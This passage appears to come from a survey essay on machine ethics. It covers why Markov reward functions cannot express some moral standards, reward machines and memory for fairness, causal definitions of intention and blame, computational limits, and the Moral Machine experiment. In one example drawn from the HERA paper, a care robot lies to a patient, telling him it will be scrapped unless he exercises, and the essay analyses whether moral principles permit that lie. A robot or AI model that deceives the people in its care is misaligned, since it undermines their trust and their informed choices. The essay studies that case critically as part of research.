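A set of acceptable policies is the closest of these to moral acceptability, because it doesn't rank what is permissible. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each form of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function can express. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. As with the two patients, whether an action is right depends on what the robot does elsewhere.

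In the main version of the theorem, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest score. A looser version lets their scores differ, as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. Suppose that on a busy day the robot may skip one of its two patients but not both. If visiting both, skipping the first and skipping the second all tie, then skipping either patient doesn't change the score, so skipping both ties with them too. Under the looser version, a reward of 1 per visit works, because visiting both scores 2, skipping one scores 1 and skipping both scores 0. But a robot that maximises this reward never skips a patient it has time to see, even though skipping one is permitted. Even under the looser version, no reward function can capture a requirement to treat the patients equally.

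Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It describes policies by how often they take each action in each state, as Svegliato and colleagues did for moral constraints. It does this for the acceptable policies and for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action. It then uses linear programming to search for rewards under which the acceptable policies tie and every fringe policy scores lower by at least a margin ε. If the largest possible ε is above 0, the algorithm returns the rewards.

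For the two patients, the fringe consists of "A, B" and "B, A". Together these plans contain the same four visits as "A, A" and "B, B", so the two pairs always have the same combined score. If the acceptable plans tie, the fringe plans have the same average score as them, so they can't both score lower. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, and the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists.

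The algorithm is fast relative to the length of the list it receives, but the designer has to write that list, and a robot with 20 states and three actions in each has about 3.5 billion policies. As with consequentialising, the designer must already know what is acceptable.

To estimate how common failure is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, there were some sets that no reward function could express. Failures became more common as the policies within a set became less alike, though they caution that such trends may not hold in other environments. Random sets are not moral standards, so the proportions are weak evidence of how many real norms would fail. The trend deserves more weight, because a tolerant standard may permit very different ways of behaving.

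Some tasks can provably be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, but not by the same reward function in all of them. A manufacturer that sells the same robot to many hospitals therefore can't assume that a reward function that works in one hospital will work in another.

### When the right action alternates

A robot that returns to the same place may have to act differently each time. Arnold and colleagues give an example in abstract symbols that would fit a robot carrying medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward, passing a desk in each direction. It has two norms:

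- After leaving the pharmacy, go to the desk and then to the ward.
- After leaving the ward, go to the desk and then somewhere other than the ward, which here can only be the pharmacy.

At the desk, the robot has to turn towards the ward on one visit and towards the pharmacy on the next. If the state records only where the robot is, no fixed policy can do this. For every reward function in an MDP, some fixed policy earns the highest expected reward, so no reward function can make the alternating route the only best one. At most, the route can tie with a policy that breaks the norms, as it would if every action earned the same reward.

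In the long run, a robot without memory breaks the norms at least half the time, and it can keep the rate that low only by tossing a fair coin at the desk. A robot that always turns towards the ward gets its first trip right, then shuttles between the ward and the desk and breaks the second norm every time. One that always turns towards the pharmacy never reaches the ward, so it breaks the first norm every time. Arnold and colleagues say that any fixed policy breaks the norms half the time, so correcting their figure strengthens their conclusion.

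### Five conditions on preferences

Counterexamples show that some standards don't fit a Markov reward function, but not what those standards have in common. Bowling and colleagues consider preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward function, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. They have also written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

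1. *Completeness*: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the rest of the gamble is the same.
4. *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
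5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same experience before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ, which is between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that every whole history has a utility. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility. But calculating that change may require remembering everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory.

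Equal treatment breaks the fifth axiom. After a long first visit, a long second visit is better than a short one, but after a short first visit it is worse. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove it, but can't reverse it. Many ordinary moral judgements also depend on what happened earlier, and they break this axiom more often than the other four. For example, refusing to hand someone £10 is wrong if you owe them the money, but not if it would be a gift.

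The independence axiom is harder to assess. Suppose a robot has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. Giving it to either is equally good, so the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient. Many people think the toss is fairer because it gives both patients a chance, an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. A defender can reply that the toss is part of the history, so getting the drug by winning a fair toss and getting it without one are different outcomes with different rewards. This is a good reply, but it makes the reward depend on the toss, so the state has to record it.

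Bowling and colleagues show that constrained MDPs can also violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot may displace at most 0.1 people per trip on average. If someone is always in the lift, always asking them to leave would exceed the limit, so always waiting is better. If the lift is empty on nine trips out of ten, always asking stays within the limit and is better than always waiting.

Absolute prohibitions violate the continuity axiom. If a prompt delivery is worth 10, a late one 7 and displacing someone −30, a robot is indifferent between delivering late and attempting a manoeuvre that has a 7.5 per cent chance of displacing someone and otherwise gets the delivery there promptly. Anyone who believes that no chance of killing a person is worth a faster delivery denies that killing has any such break-even point. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* turns this view into a "Safety First" axiom, under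 which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. The paper builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that if preferences satisfy the first three axioms but not continuity, a list of utilities in order of priority can represent them, but a single number cannot.

As with the delays at the lift, a large penalty can have the same effect as the prohibition only in the cases the model includes. If every risky manoeuvre has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of displacing someone, any penalty above 2,990 makes the robot accept the delay. But with a penalty of 3,000, a new manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million chance of displacing someone would be worth about 9.997, and the robot would take it.

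Completeness may fail as well. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. A nurse may be unable to say whether it matters more to respect a patient's refusal or to prevent a fall. A slight extra advantage on one side may not settle the matter, as it would if she found the two equally important. Transitivity looks safer. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal could violate it, though the circular ranking Martin Peterson suggested for moral dilemmas would violate it.

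Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they always produce the same histories. Some moral views reject this assumption. In one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, one policy is acceptable and another is not, even though they differ only in a state that the robot never reaches. Bowling and colleagues regard such a preference as outside their account of goals. But someone who cares what a robot *would* have done, as with the two delivery robots that waited for different reasons, might have that preference.

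### The worst-off patient, the gamble and the fire exit

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, regard such axioms as difficult to use in practice and instead examine three kinds of task that designers might want. They conclude that Markov rewards can express almost no tasks of these kinds. This conclusion depends on defining a task as a ranking of all policies. If a task is instead a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, they show that there is always a reward function that makes that policy the best. They prefer the stricter definition because robots in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so it matters which of the others score well.

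The first kind is multi-objective. Suppose a home-care robot has a separate reward for how well it serves each of two patients, and should do as well as it can by whichever patient fares worse. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward function reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. The worst-off rule is not equivalent to a weighted sum, except in trivial cases such as when the same patient always fares worse, so a single Markov reward function generally can't express it. Strict priorities generally can't be expressed either, for the same reason. Skalse and Abate compare their result with the economist John Harsanyi's "Utilitarian Theorem" of 1955. A designer who combines patients' interests in one Markov reward function has to weigh and add them as a utilitarian would, even without intending to.

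The worst-off rule also has a flaw, because it compares what the patients can *expect*. A robot that tossed a coin and then spent all its time with the winner would satisfy the rule as well as one that divided its time equally, even though the loser would get none of its time.

The second kind is sensitive to risk. Suppose a rescue robot can save five people for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving eleven. The gamble saves 5.5 people on average, but a designer might reasonably prefer the certain rescue. Rewarding the square root of the number saved makes the robot prefer it too, since saving five people is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But if the robot saves people one at a time, the first rescue has to earn 1 and the second 0.41, and a reward that depends only on the current rescue can't tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if γ is at least 0.5 and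 two Markov reward functions rank all trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only in scale and starting point. Designers therefore can't make a robot cautious by shrinking the gaps between higher totals while keeping the order. Skalse and Abate accept that this is sometimes possible in a particular environment where many trajectories can't occur, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

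Some of the attitudes to risk that a reward function cannot express are no loss. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty for variance, its best policy is to choose 1 after bad luck and 0 after good luck, giving up a benefit to keep its total predictable.

The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call "modal", concerns what *could* have happened. Their example is an instruction always to be able to return to the starting point, whether or not the robot ever does. A moral example is a robot that parks in front of a fire exit for an hour. Even if nothing bad happens because there is no fire, people can still object that they couldn't have got out.

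For any one building, an ordinary reward function can express the rule, because the designer can find the places where a parked robot would trap people and penalise parking there. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses such a rule in every environment, unless the rule doesn't really depend on what is possible. Parking in front of a door might be harmless in a building with a second exit but dangerous in one without. Skalse and Abate object that listing the places by hand is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let robots learn in unfamiliar environments. This matters less to a delivery company that has floor plans than to a manufacturer that doesn't know where its robots will go.

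Robots may still be able to carry out such tasks by optimisation. Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms for some tasks of each kind. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list several ways of stating goals that are more expressive than Markov reward, including strict rankings, constraints, temporal logic and satisficing. Satisficing accepts any option that is good enough, so it comes closest to moral permission, but Abel and Ho give its computational advantages as "unknown". Markov reward remains popular partly because it suits dynamic programming, which many planning and learning algorithms use.

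### Giving the robot a memory

The standard reply to these theorems is to include more of the past in the state, as with the two patients. A common tool for this is a reward machine, which *RM-VLM* (2026) defines as a finite-state machine that encodes a reward function. At each step, the machine receives a list of which facts are true, such as "the robot has reached the ward". It then moves to one of a limited number of internal states, and the reward depends on the move. The robot chooses its action based on both its own state and the machine's.

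The reward machine for the medicine robot needs only two states, "last at the pharmacy" and "last at the ward". The one for the two patients records the length of the first visit and gives a reward if the second visit is equally long. Reward machines also suit tasks with a fixed order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three jobs in the right order.

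*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a reward machine holds enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms work. It also points out that ordinary reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, which would be a problem if the rewards came from people whose ratings varied from day to day. The paper extends the machines to handle noise.

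A record of the past doesn't fix every failure of a reward function. It can't establish a break-even chance of killing someone for a person who denies that one exists, and it can't make justice and mercy comparable. It also doesn't show whether people could have got past the robot at the fire exit, which requires a model of the building.

Finite memory is not always enough either. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) study fairness between people affected by a series of decisions in *Remembering to Be Fair*. They give each person a score based on the history so far, such as the number of doughnuts received. They prove that a finite memory can keep track of the scores only if there are finitely many possible values and a finite-state machine can work out the current one from the history. A count that can grow forever has infinitely many possible values, so a finite memory can't track it.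 Alamdari and colleagues note that real systems don't run forever, so in practice they can often store the counts.

The number of possible counts can still be very large. In one of their simulations, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, or wastes it if that customer is absent, which allows about 97 million possible sets of counts. To learn faster, their algorithm works out what would have followed from each real experience if the counts had been different, and learns from those imagined cases too. It achieved fairer results than the other learning methods they tested.

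In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) trained a learner to share out two items at each step among ten recipients, two of whom consistently had greater needs. With a complete record of past shares, it learned to be fair over periods of up to 500 steps, but over 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a learner with no memory.

One proposal is for the robot to gradually forget what it has given out. At each step, it multiplies each person's total by a factor below 1 and adds whatever that person has just received. With a factor of 0.9, a past share loses half its weight in about 7 steps, and with 0.99 in about 69. Forgetting keeps the totals within fixed limits however long the robot runs, and learners that forgot could still share fairly over 10,000 steps. The best factor depended on the measure of fairness. A learner that maximised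 the product of everyone's totals needed only 0.9, while one that maximised the smallest total needed 0.99.

Kumar and Yeoh support forgetting with psychological research showing that people forgive older wrongs more readily. That research is evidence of what people accept, but it doesn't show that a patient whom the robot neglected last year has a weaker claim than one it neglected last week. Engineers still decide that question when they choose a factor because it makes learning easier.

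### Which history matters

Even if a robot has unlimited memory, someone has to decide which facts it records and when it judges them. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In the first, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B receives the same in each of the last two. In the second, both receive 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, so a robot that checks fairness only at the end would rate the plans equally, while one that checks every month would rate the second as fairer. People in country B could die while waiting for doses, which is a good reason to check every month, but that reason depends on what vaccines do rather than on the mathematics of fairness.

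Arnold and colleagues point out that if each state contained the robot's entire history, the robot would never be in the same state twice and so could not generalise from its experience. It would need either "moral grouping", which merges states that are morally alike, or "moral splitting", which separates states that look the same but have morally different pasts. They add that either process would probably have to come from outside the inverse reinforcement learning they criticise. It would also have to come from outside a reward machine, since the designer chooses which facts the machine receives.

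An example from Kumar and Yeoh shows how much an allocation can depend on whether the robot keeps a complete record of past allocations or gradually forgets them. Alice is the only recipient for ten steps, and then Bob arrives. Suppose there is one item worth 1 at each step, and the robot tries to make the smaller of their totals as large as possible. With a complete record, Bob receives the next ten items in a row. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, he receives five before Alice gets another. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that making Alice wait for Bob to catch up could be unfair to her, because she took nothing from him while he was away. But if Bob had been there from the start and the robot had passed him over ten times, the totals would be the same, and he would have a strong claim to all ten items. Under either rule, the robot treats these two cases identically unless its state also records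 who was present.

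## Whether a robot's model can represent intention, blame and harm

An objective can score only what the robot's model represents, so much of the dispute about objectives is about which variables the state or Bayesian network should include and which causal links connect them. The model needs more than probabilities, because moral judgement also depends on what caused what and on what would otherwise have happened.

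### From probabilities to causes

In the Bayesian network for the lift, seeing a person check a watch raises the probability that the person is in a hurry from 0.5 to 0.8. If the robot asks the time and the person checks the watch to answer, the glance is not evidence of a hurry, so the probability should stay at 0.5. A robot that uses only the network's conditional probabilities would still raise it to 0.8, because those probabilities are the same whether the robot only saw the glance or caused it.

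A causal model represents this distinction. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes and from background factors outside the model. To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Asking the time sets "checks watch" to true, so its value no longer depends on the hurry.

The same step makes it possible to calculate what would have happened otherwise. On the "but-for" test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example where this test fails. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, yet Suzy clearly broke it. The paper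 therefore uses a definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, which can hold other facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

### Harm as a side effect and as a means

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses influence diagrams to define intention. The agent intended any outcome that belongs to a smallest set of outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change the agent's best plan. Other foreseen outcomes are side effects.

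They apply this to two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone throws a switch, which sends it towards one person instead. In the side-track version, diverting the trolley is enough to save the five. In the loop-track version, the track curves back towards the five, so the switch saves them only because hitting the one person stops the trolley. Saving the five scores 5, the one death scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. The table gives the value of throwing the switch, before subtracting a tiny penalty for the effort.

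| Outcome removed from the diagram | Side track | Loop track |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| The one person's death | 5 | 5 |
| The collision with that person | 5 | 0 |
| The rescue of the five | −1 | −1 |

On the side track, the agent would throw the switch even if the trolley hit nobody, so the collision is a side effect. On the loop track, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch if the trolley hit nobody, so the collision is intended. The death is not intended, because the agent would still act if the person survived being hit. A robot that counted only deaths and rescues would give both cases a score of 4 and treat them alike, but earlier experiments found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track.

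This result depends heavily on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the loop model uses one variable for both the collision and the death, the agent intended the death too.

Whether a model counts an outcome as intended also depends on the alternatives it considers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare an act with everything else the agent could have done, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's later definition compares it only with a chosen "reference set". *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes this difference as important. Suppose someone can save George (worth 9), save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of shoes (worth 8.5), or do nothing (worth 0), and saves George. Compared with doing nothing, this person intends only to save George. If the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, the person also intends to spare the shoes. Halpern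 and Kleiman-Weiner would include that option because society views it as the moral choice. The modeller may therefore need to judge what someone ought to have done before working out what they intended.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their account on 100 people, using eleven layouts with different numbers of strangers, or the agent's brother, on the tracks. Participants judged whether throwing the switch was permissible and whether the agent did it to kill or to save. To predict permissibility, the model gave a weight of 0.8 to the probability that the agent intended harm and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lost. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average answers, or 0.95 with three adjustable parameters instead of five.

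The fit of 0.97 is impressive, but it does not test the distinction in the table. All eleven layouts used the side track, so the experiment varied who would die but not whether the harm was a means. For the loop track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked only that their model matched the direction of the earlier findings.

### Degrees of blame

People can also deserve blame for harm they did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure the blame for an act by comparing it with an alternative:

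blame = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is how much the act raised the probability of the bad outcome, or 0 if it did not raise it. The larger N is, the less cost excuses the agent. N must exceed the cost of every available act. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blame is the highest value that the formula gives for any of them.

Suppose a person at the lift leaves 60 per cent of the time when asked, and waiting would delay the robot by 3 minutes. Asking raises the probability of displacement by 0.6, but the delay the robot avoids reduces its blame by an amount that depends on N. If N is 4, the blame for asking is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. If N is 30, it is 0.6 × 27/30 = 0.54. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of this reduction is "somewhat subjective", so a designer who penalised blame instead of displacement would still have to make a moral judgement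 in choosing N.

The designer also has to decide whose probabilities to use. A drunk driver may believe that an accident is unlikely, but this is no excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the driver should have had. By the same reasoning, a robot's poor Bayesian network would not excuse a collision if its makers should have built a better one.

Harm caused by a group poses a further problem. Suppose ten parked delivery robots block a pavement, and moving only one would not clear it. Each robot's blame for the obstruction is 0, although a company that owned all ten could easily have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case of overfishing and suggest treating the group as a single agent, but they leave open how to divide the blame among its members and how to combine blame with intention.

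### Double effect in robot software

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel's *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* describes HERA, a software library that uses such distinctions to judge actions by several moral principles. A robot called IMMANUEL uses HERA to explain its verdicts aloud. For each situation, a designer supplies the possible actions, their consequences, the causal links, the agent's intentions and a utility for each outcome.

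One of the principles is double effect, which permits an act only if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends some good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad.

HERA also includes a utilitarian principle, which permits only the acts with the highest total utility, and a Pareto principle, which permits an act unless an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. Lindner and colleagues tried all three principles on the side-track trolley problem and two other cases. In one, a boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person overboard. In the other, a care robot tells Mr Smith that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but it makes him healthy. His false belief scores −1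 and his health scores 5.

| Principle | Throw the switch | Throw the man overboard | Lie to Mr Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Required | Required | Required |
| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Optional | Required | Optional |

Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means of getting Mr Smith to exercise. More surprisingly, it permits throwing the man overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of his death, since he would have drowned anyway. This is the same mistake as in the case of Suzy and Billy. A better definition would make the throw a cause, but double effect would still permit it. In this model, the boat floats because the man has left it, not because he dies, so his death is still not a means. To forbid the act, the designer would have to give throwing someone overboard a negative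 utility of its own.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, found a similar problem in Juno, their re-implementation of HERA. They wanted a smart home to turn on the lights and evacuate people if a fire broke out in the dark. They gave the lights a utility of −1 for using electricity and people's safety a utility of 10. But people needed the lights to find their way out, so a bad consequence was a means to a good one, and the software forbade the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights, which would make it a harmless side effect. They conclude that approval from the people affected is not enough to show that a model is correct, because few of them would have noticed the fault.

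The lift example has the same weakness. The robot needs the person to leave, but not to be late. If the designer attaches the penalty of 4 to leaving, double effect forbids the request, because leaving is the means to a prompt delivery. If the designer attaches it to the resulting delay, double effect permits the request. Either way, an ordinary MDP gives a successful request a score of 6.

Other researchers have made these checks easier to add to robots. Lindner and colleagues extended them from single actions to whole plans, as *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes, since an action may be harmless only as part of a plan. For example, a robot might switch a trolley towards five people so that it can then switch it onto an empty track. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord developed a version that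 can be layered on an existing system, including a Bayesian network, if the system exposes certain parameters. A network that contains only beliefs would presumably need actions and goals first, since double effect depends on both.

### Rewarding a robot for avoiding blame

A designer can also put causal judgements into the reward. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, illustrates this with Albert, who is camping in a dry forest. Camping at a safe site gives a reward of 10. An unsafe site is easier to reach and gives 20, but a campfire there burns down the forest, which gives −100. A pyromaniac will eventually burn down the forest anyway. Albert's total is therefore −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so an ordinary reinforcement learner burns down the forest.

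Herlau's method penalizes the agent for a forest fire in proportion to its blame. The designer supplies a causal model and specifies how the agent's states set its variables. After a fire, the algorithm finds the actual causes and estimates how much longer the agent could have delayed each one. If the agent's act leaves 2 steps before a cause occurs, and the best alternative would have left 20, the agent's blame for that cause is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. The algorithm multiplies the penalty for the fire by the agent's highest blame for any one cause.

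The trained agent's blame was 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Unsafe camping was therefore worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9, and safe camping 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The agent learned to camp safely. It averaged about −90 on the original rewards, compared with −80 for the ordinary learner.

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, Albert has no blame for the fire, because the forest is certain to burn whatever he does. They accept such results, saying that someone who votes for a candidate has no blame for the outcome if the army is certain to install that candidate even after a loss. Two published definitions therefore lead to almost opposite conclusions about the same campfire, and a designer would need a moral reason to choose between them.

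Herlau's formula also goes further than his stated principle that agents are not to blame for events they did not cause, because it implies a duty to prevent harm. If phoning a ranger would delay the pyromaniac from 10 steps to 40, an agent that knew this and didn't phone would have a blame of 0.75. Many people would agree that the agent deserved some blame.

Herlau acknowledges that his agent still maximises reward. His result supports defenders of a single reward function, who can say that the function could also include causation and blame. But the designer had to build the causal model first.

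### Learning about blame from data

In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) tried to learn models of moral responsibility from data, using Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blame. Their data included simulated decisions about lung cancer, records from a management game and a survey of trolley problems. The survey has 360 answers to 30 dilemmas, which implies 12 participants. In every dilemma, the learned model gave the highest probability to the decision that most participants had chosen.

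The blame scores are harder to check. Hammond and Belle say that checking them may be impossible without an extensive survey of opinion, so they test only whether the scores are 0 when they should be and rise when they should. In one case, throwing a switch to save a crowd may kill the participant's own family. When the probability that the family is on the side track rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for their deaths roughly doubles, as expected, from 0.264 to 0.554.

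However, both scores seem too high. Participants read that the switch works only 60 per cent of the time, so the probability of killing the family is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The blame formula can lower but not raise these figures. With so few participants, the model may have learned the wrong reliability for the switch.

Missing information can even reverse the blame. Hammond and Belle assume that their data record whatever influenced each decision. Suppose a care robot looks after 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and calls an ambulance for 90 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones. Severely ill patients die 30 per cent of the time with an ambulance and 50 per cent without, and mildly ill patients always survive. Calling an ambulance for everybody would therefore give a death rate of 15 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for calling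 none. But if the data omit severity, calling an ambulance seems to raise the risk of death by 22 percentage points, because 27 of the 100 patients who get one die, compared with 5 of the 100 who do not.

More data would not solve this problem if nobody recorded severity, and it would not settle what counts as harm. Car designers can define harm by the speed at which a collision causes serious injury, but no such measurement shows whether Mr Smith's false belief harms him if it makes him healthier. Lindner and colleagues mention that the lie could be seen as bad in itself or as bad because of the belief it causes. Double effect forbids it on either view. But a designer who saw nothing wrong with a helpful false belief would give it a utility of 0, and the software would then permit the lie.

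### How hard the calculations become

Even a complete and correct model may be too large for a robot to use. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains why with the example of a salad bar. A salad's taste depends on how its ingredients combine, so finding the best salad means checking every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years to check at one per second. A robot choosing which of 30 actions to combine faces the same number of options.

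Inference is also hard. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. This means that, on a widely believed assumption, no algorithm can do either quickly for every large network. Faster processors would not remove this problem, just as they would not remove the problem of the uncomputable POMDPs that Abel and colleagues acknowledge.

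These results are for the worst cases, and many networks are easier to solve. In a chain, such as the one from the appointment to the hurry to the watch, the time grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Hammond and Belle used logical constraints to rule out impossible situations in their trolley survey, leaving 180 of about 8.4 million combinations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that identifying intentions is very hard in general, but think it is manageable when only a few outcomes matter to the agent. Stenseke warns that a network simple enough to solve may leave out real causal links.

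Some principles are also easier to apply than others. Stenseke cites 2020 work by Lindner and colleagues showing that the time needed to check a plan for forbidden acts grows only in proportion to the plan's size, whereas utilitarian checks can become intractable. This is a practical argument for constraints, provided someone has already decided which acts to forbid.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that computational limits constrain human morality too. He suggests that a moral theory may need revising if it requires calculations that no one could finish. People approximate all the time, and nobody condemns a nurse for failing to consider a billion possible plans. A robot that approximates could therefore still behave acceptably, but its builders could not promise that it would always find the best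 action.

Missing a rare harm in simulation is a bigger problem for absolute prohibitions than for estimates of average reward. Suppose a robot tests a manoeuvre by simulating it 1,000 times, and the true chance of hitting someone is 1 in 10,000. There is about a 90 per cent chance that no simulation will include a collision, so the robot will probably conclude that the manoeuvre is safe. This error hardly affects the estimated average reward unless the penalty for a collision is enormous, but it can lead the robot to break a rule that allows no risk. Reducing the chance of missing the danger to 5 per cent would take about 30,000 simulations.

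Unlike a person acting in an emergency, a robot's designers also choose its approximations in advance, and they may install them in thousands of machines. They therefore have much less excuse for a bad approximation than a nurse who misjudges an emergency and can say that there was no time to think.

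## Whether public expectations are a stable target

Even a perfect causal model would not show designers what people want a robot to do. Many designers hope to learn that from surveys, votes or demonstrations, which assumes that the public's expectations are reasonably consistent. If people's answers depend on where they live, how a question describes the robot or whether they expect to ride in it, an objective that matches some of those answers will conflict with others.

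### Forty million decisions

The largest attempt to measure such expectations is the Moral Machine, the website that supplied the data for the voting-based system. It opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part, according to the paper's manuscript.

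In each dilemma, a self-driving car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session contained 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six features: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The site also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the team estimate the effect of each feature while averaging over the others.

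Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones, so visitors choosing between a young group and an elderly one spared the young about three times out of four.

The 49-point gap in favour of sparing the young may overstate support for protecting them, because visitors had no way to answer that age should make no difference. If 49 per cent of visitors always spared the young, and the other 51 per cent thought age irrelevant and chose on other grounds, the gap would still be 49 points. The result is therefore compatible with a narrow majority agreeing with Germany's ethics commission, which forbids distinctions based on age. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow the public on this, but they predict a strong backlash when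 a car sacrifices children.

Preferences also differed by region. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women and fit people. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality gave more protection to characters of high social status. A manufacturer that matched its cars to local expectations would therefore favor executives over homeless people most strongly in the most unequal countries.

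People agreed more about the direction of these preferences than about their strength. Among the 492,921 visitors who described themselves in a survey, no split by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences the team measured. Agreement on direction would be enough to settle many votes between two options. But a reward function must also specify how much each feature matters, and the countries differ on that.

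Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors to their site were self-selected and may not represent their countries, and that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a worldwide average mostly reflects the places where the site was popular. However, countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49), which would be unlikely if people had clicked carelessly.

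A more serious limitation for robot designers is that every outcome in the questions was certain, as it was for the voting-based system. A real car has to decide, for example, how much extra risk to a cyclist is worth a smoother ride for its passengers, and forty million answers about certain deaths do not help much with that decision.

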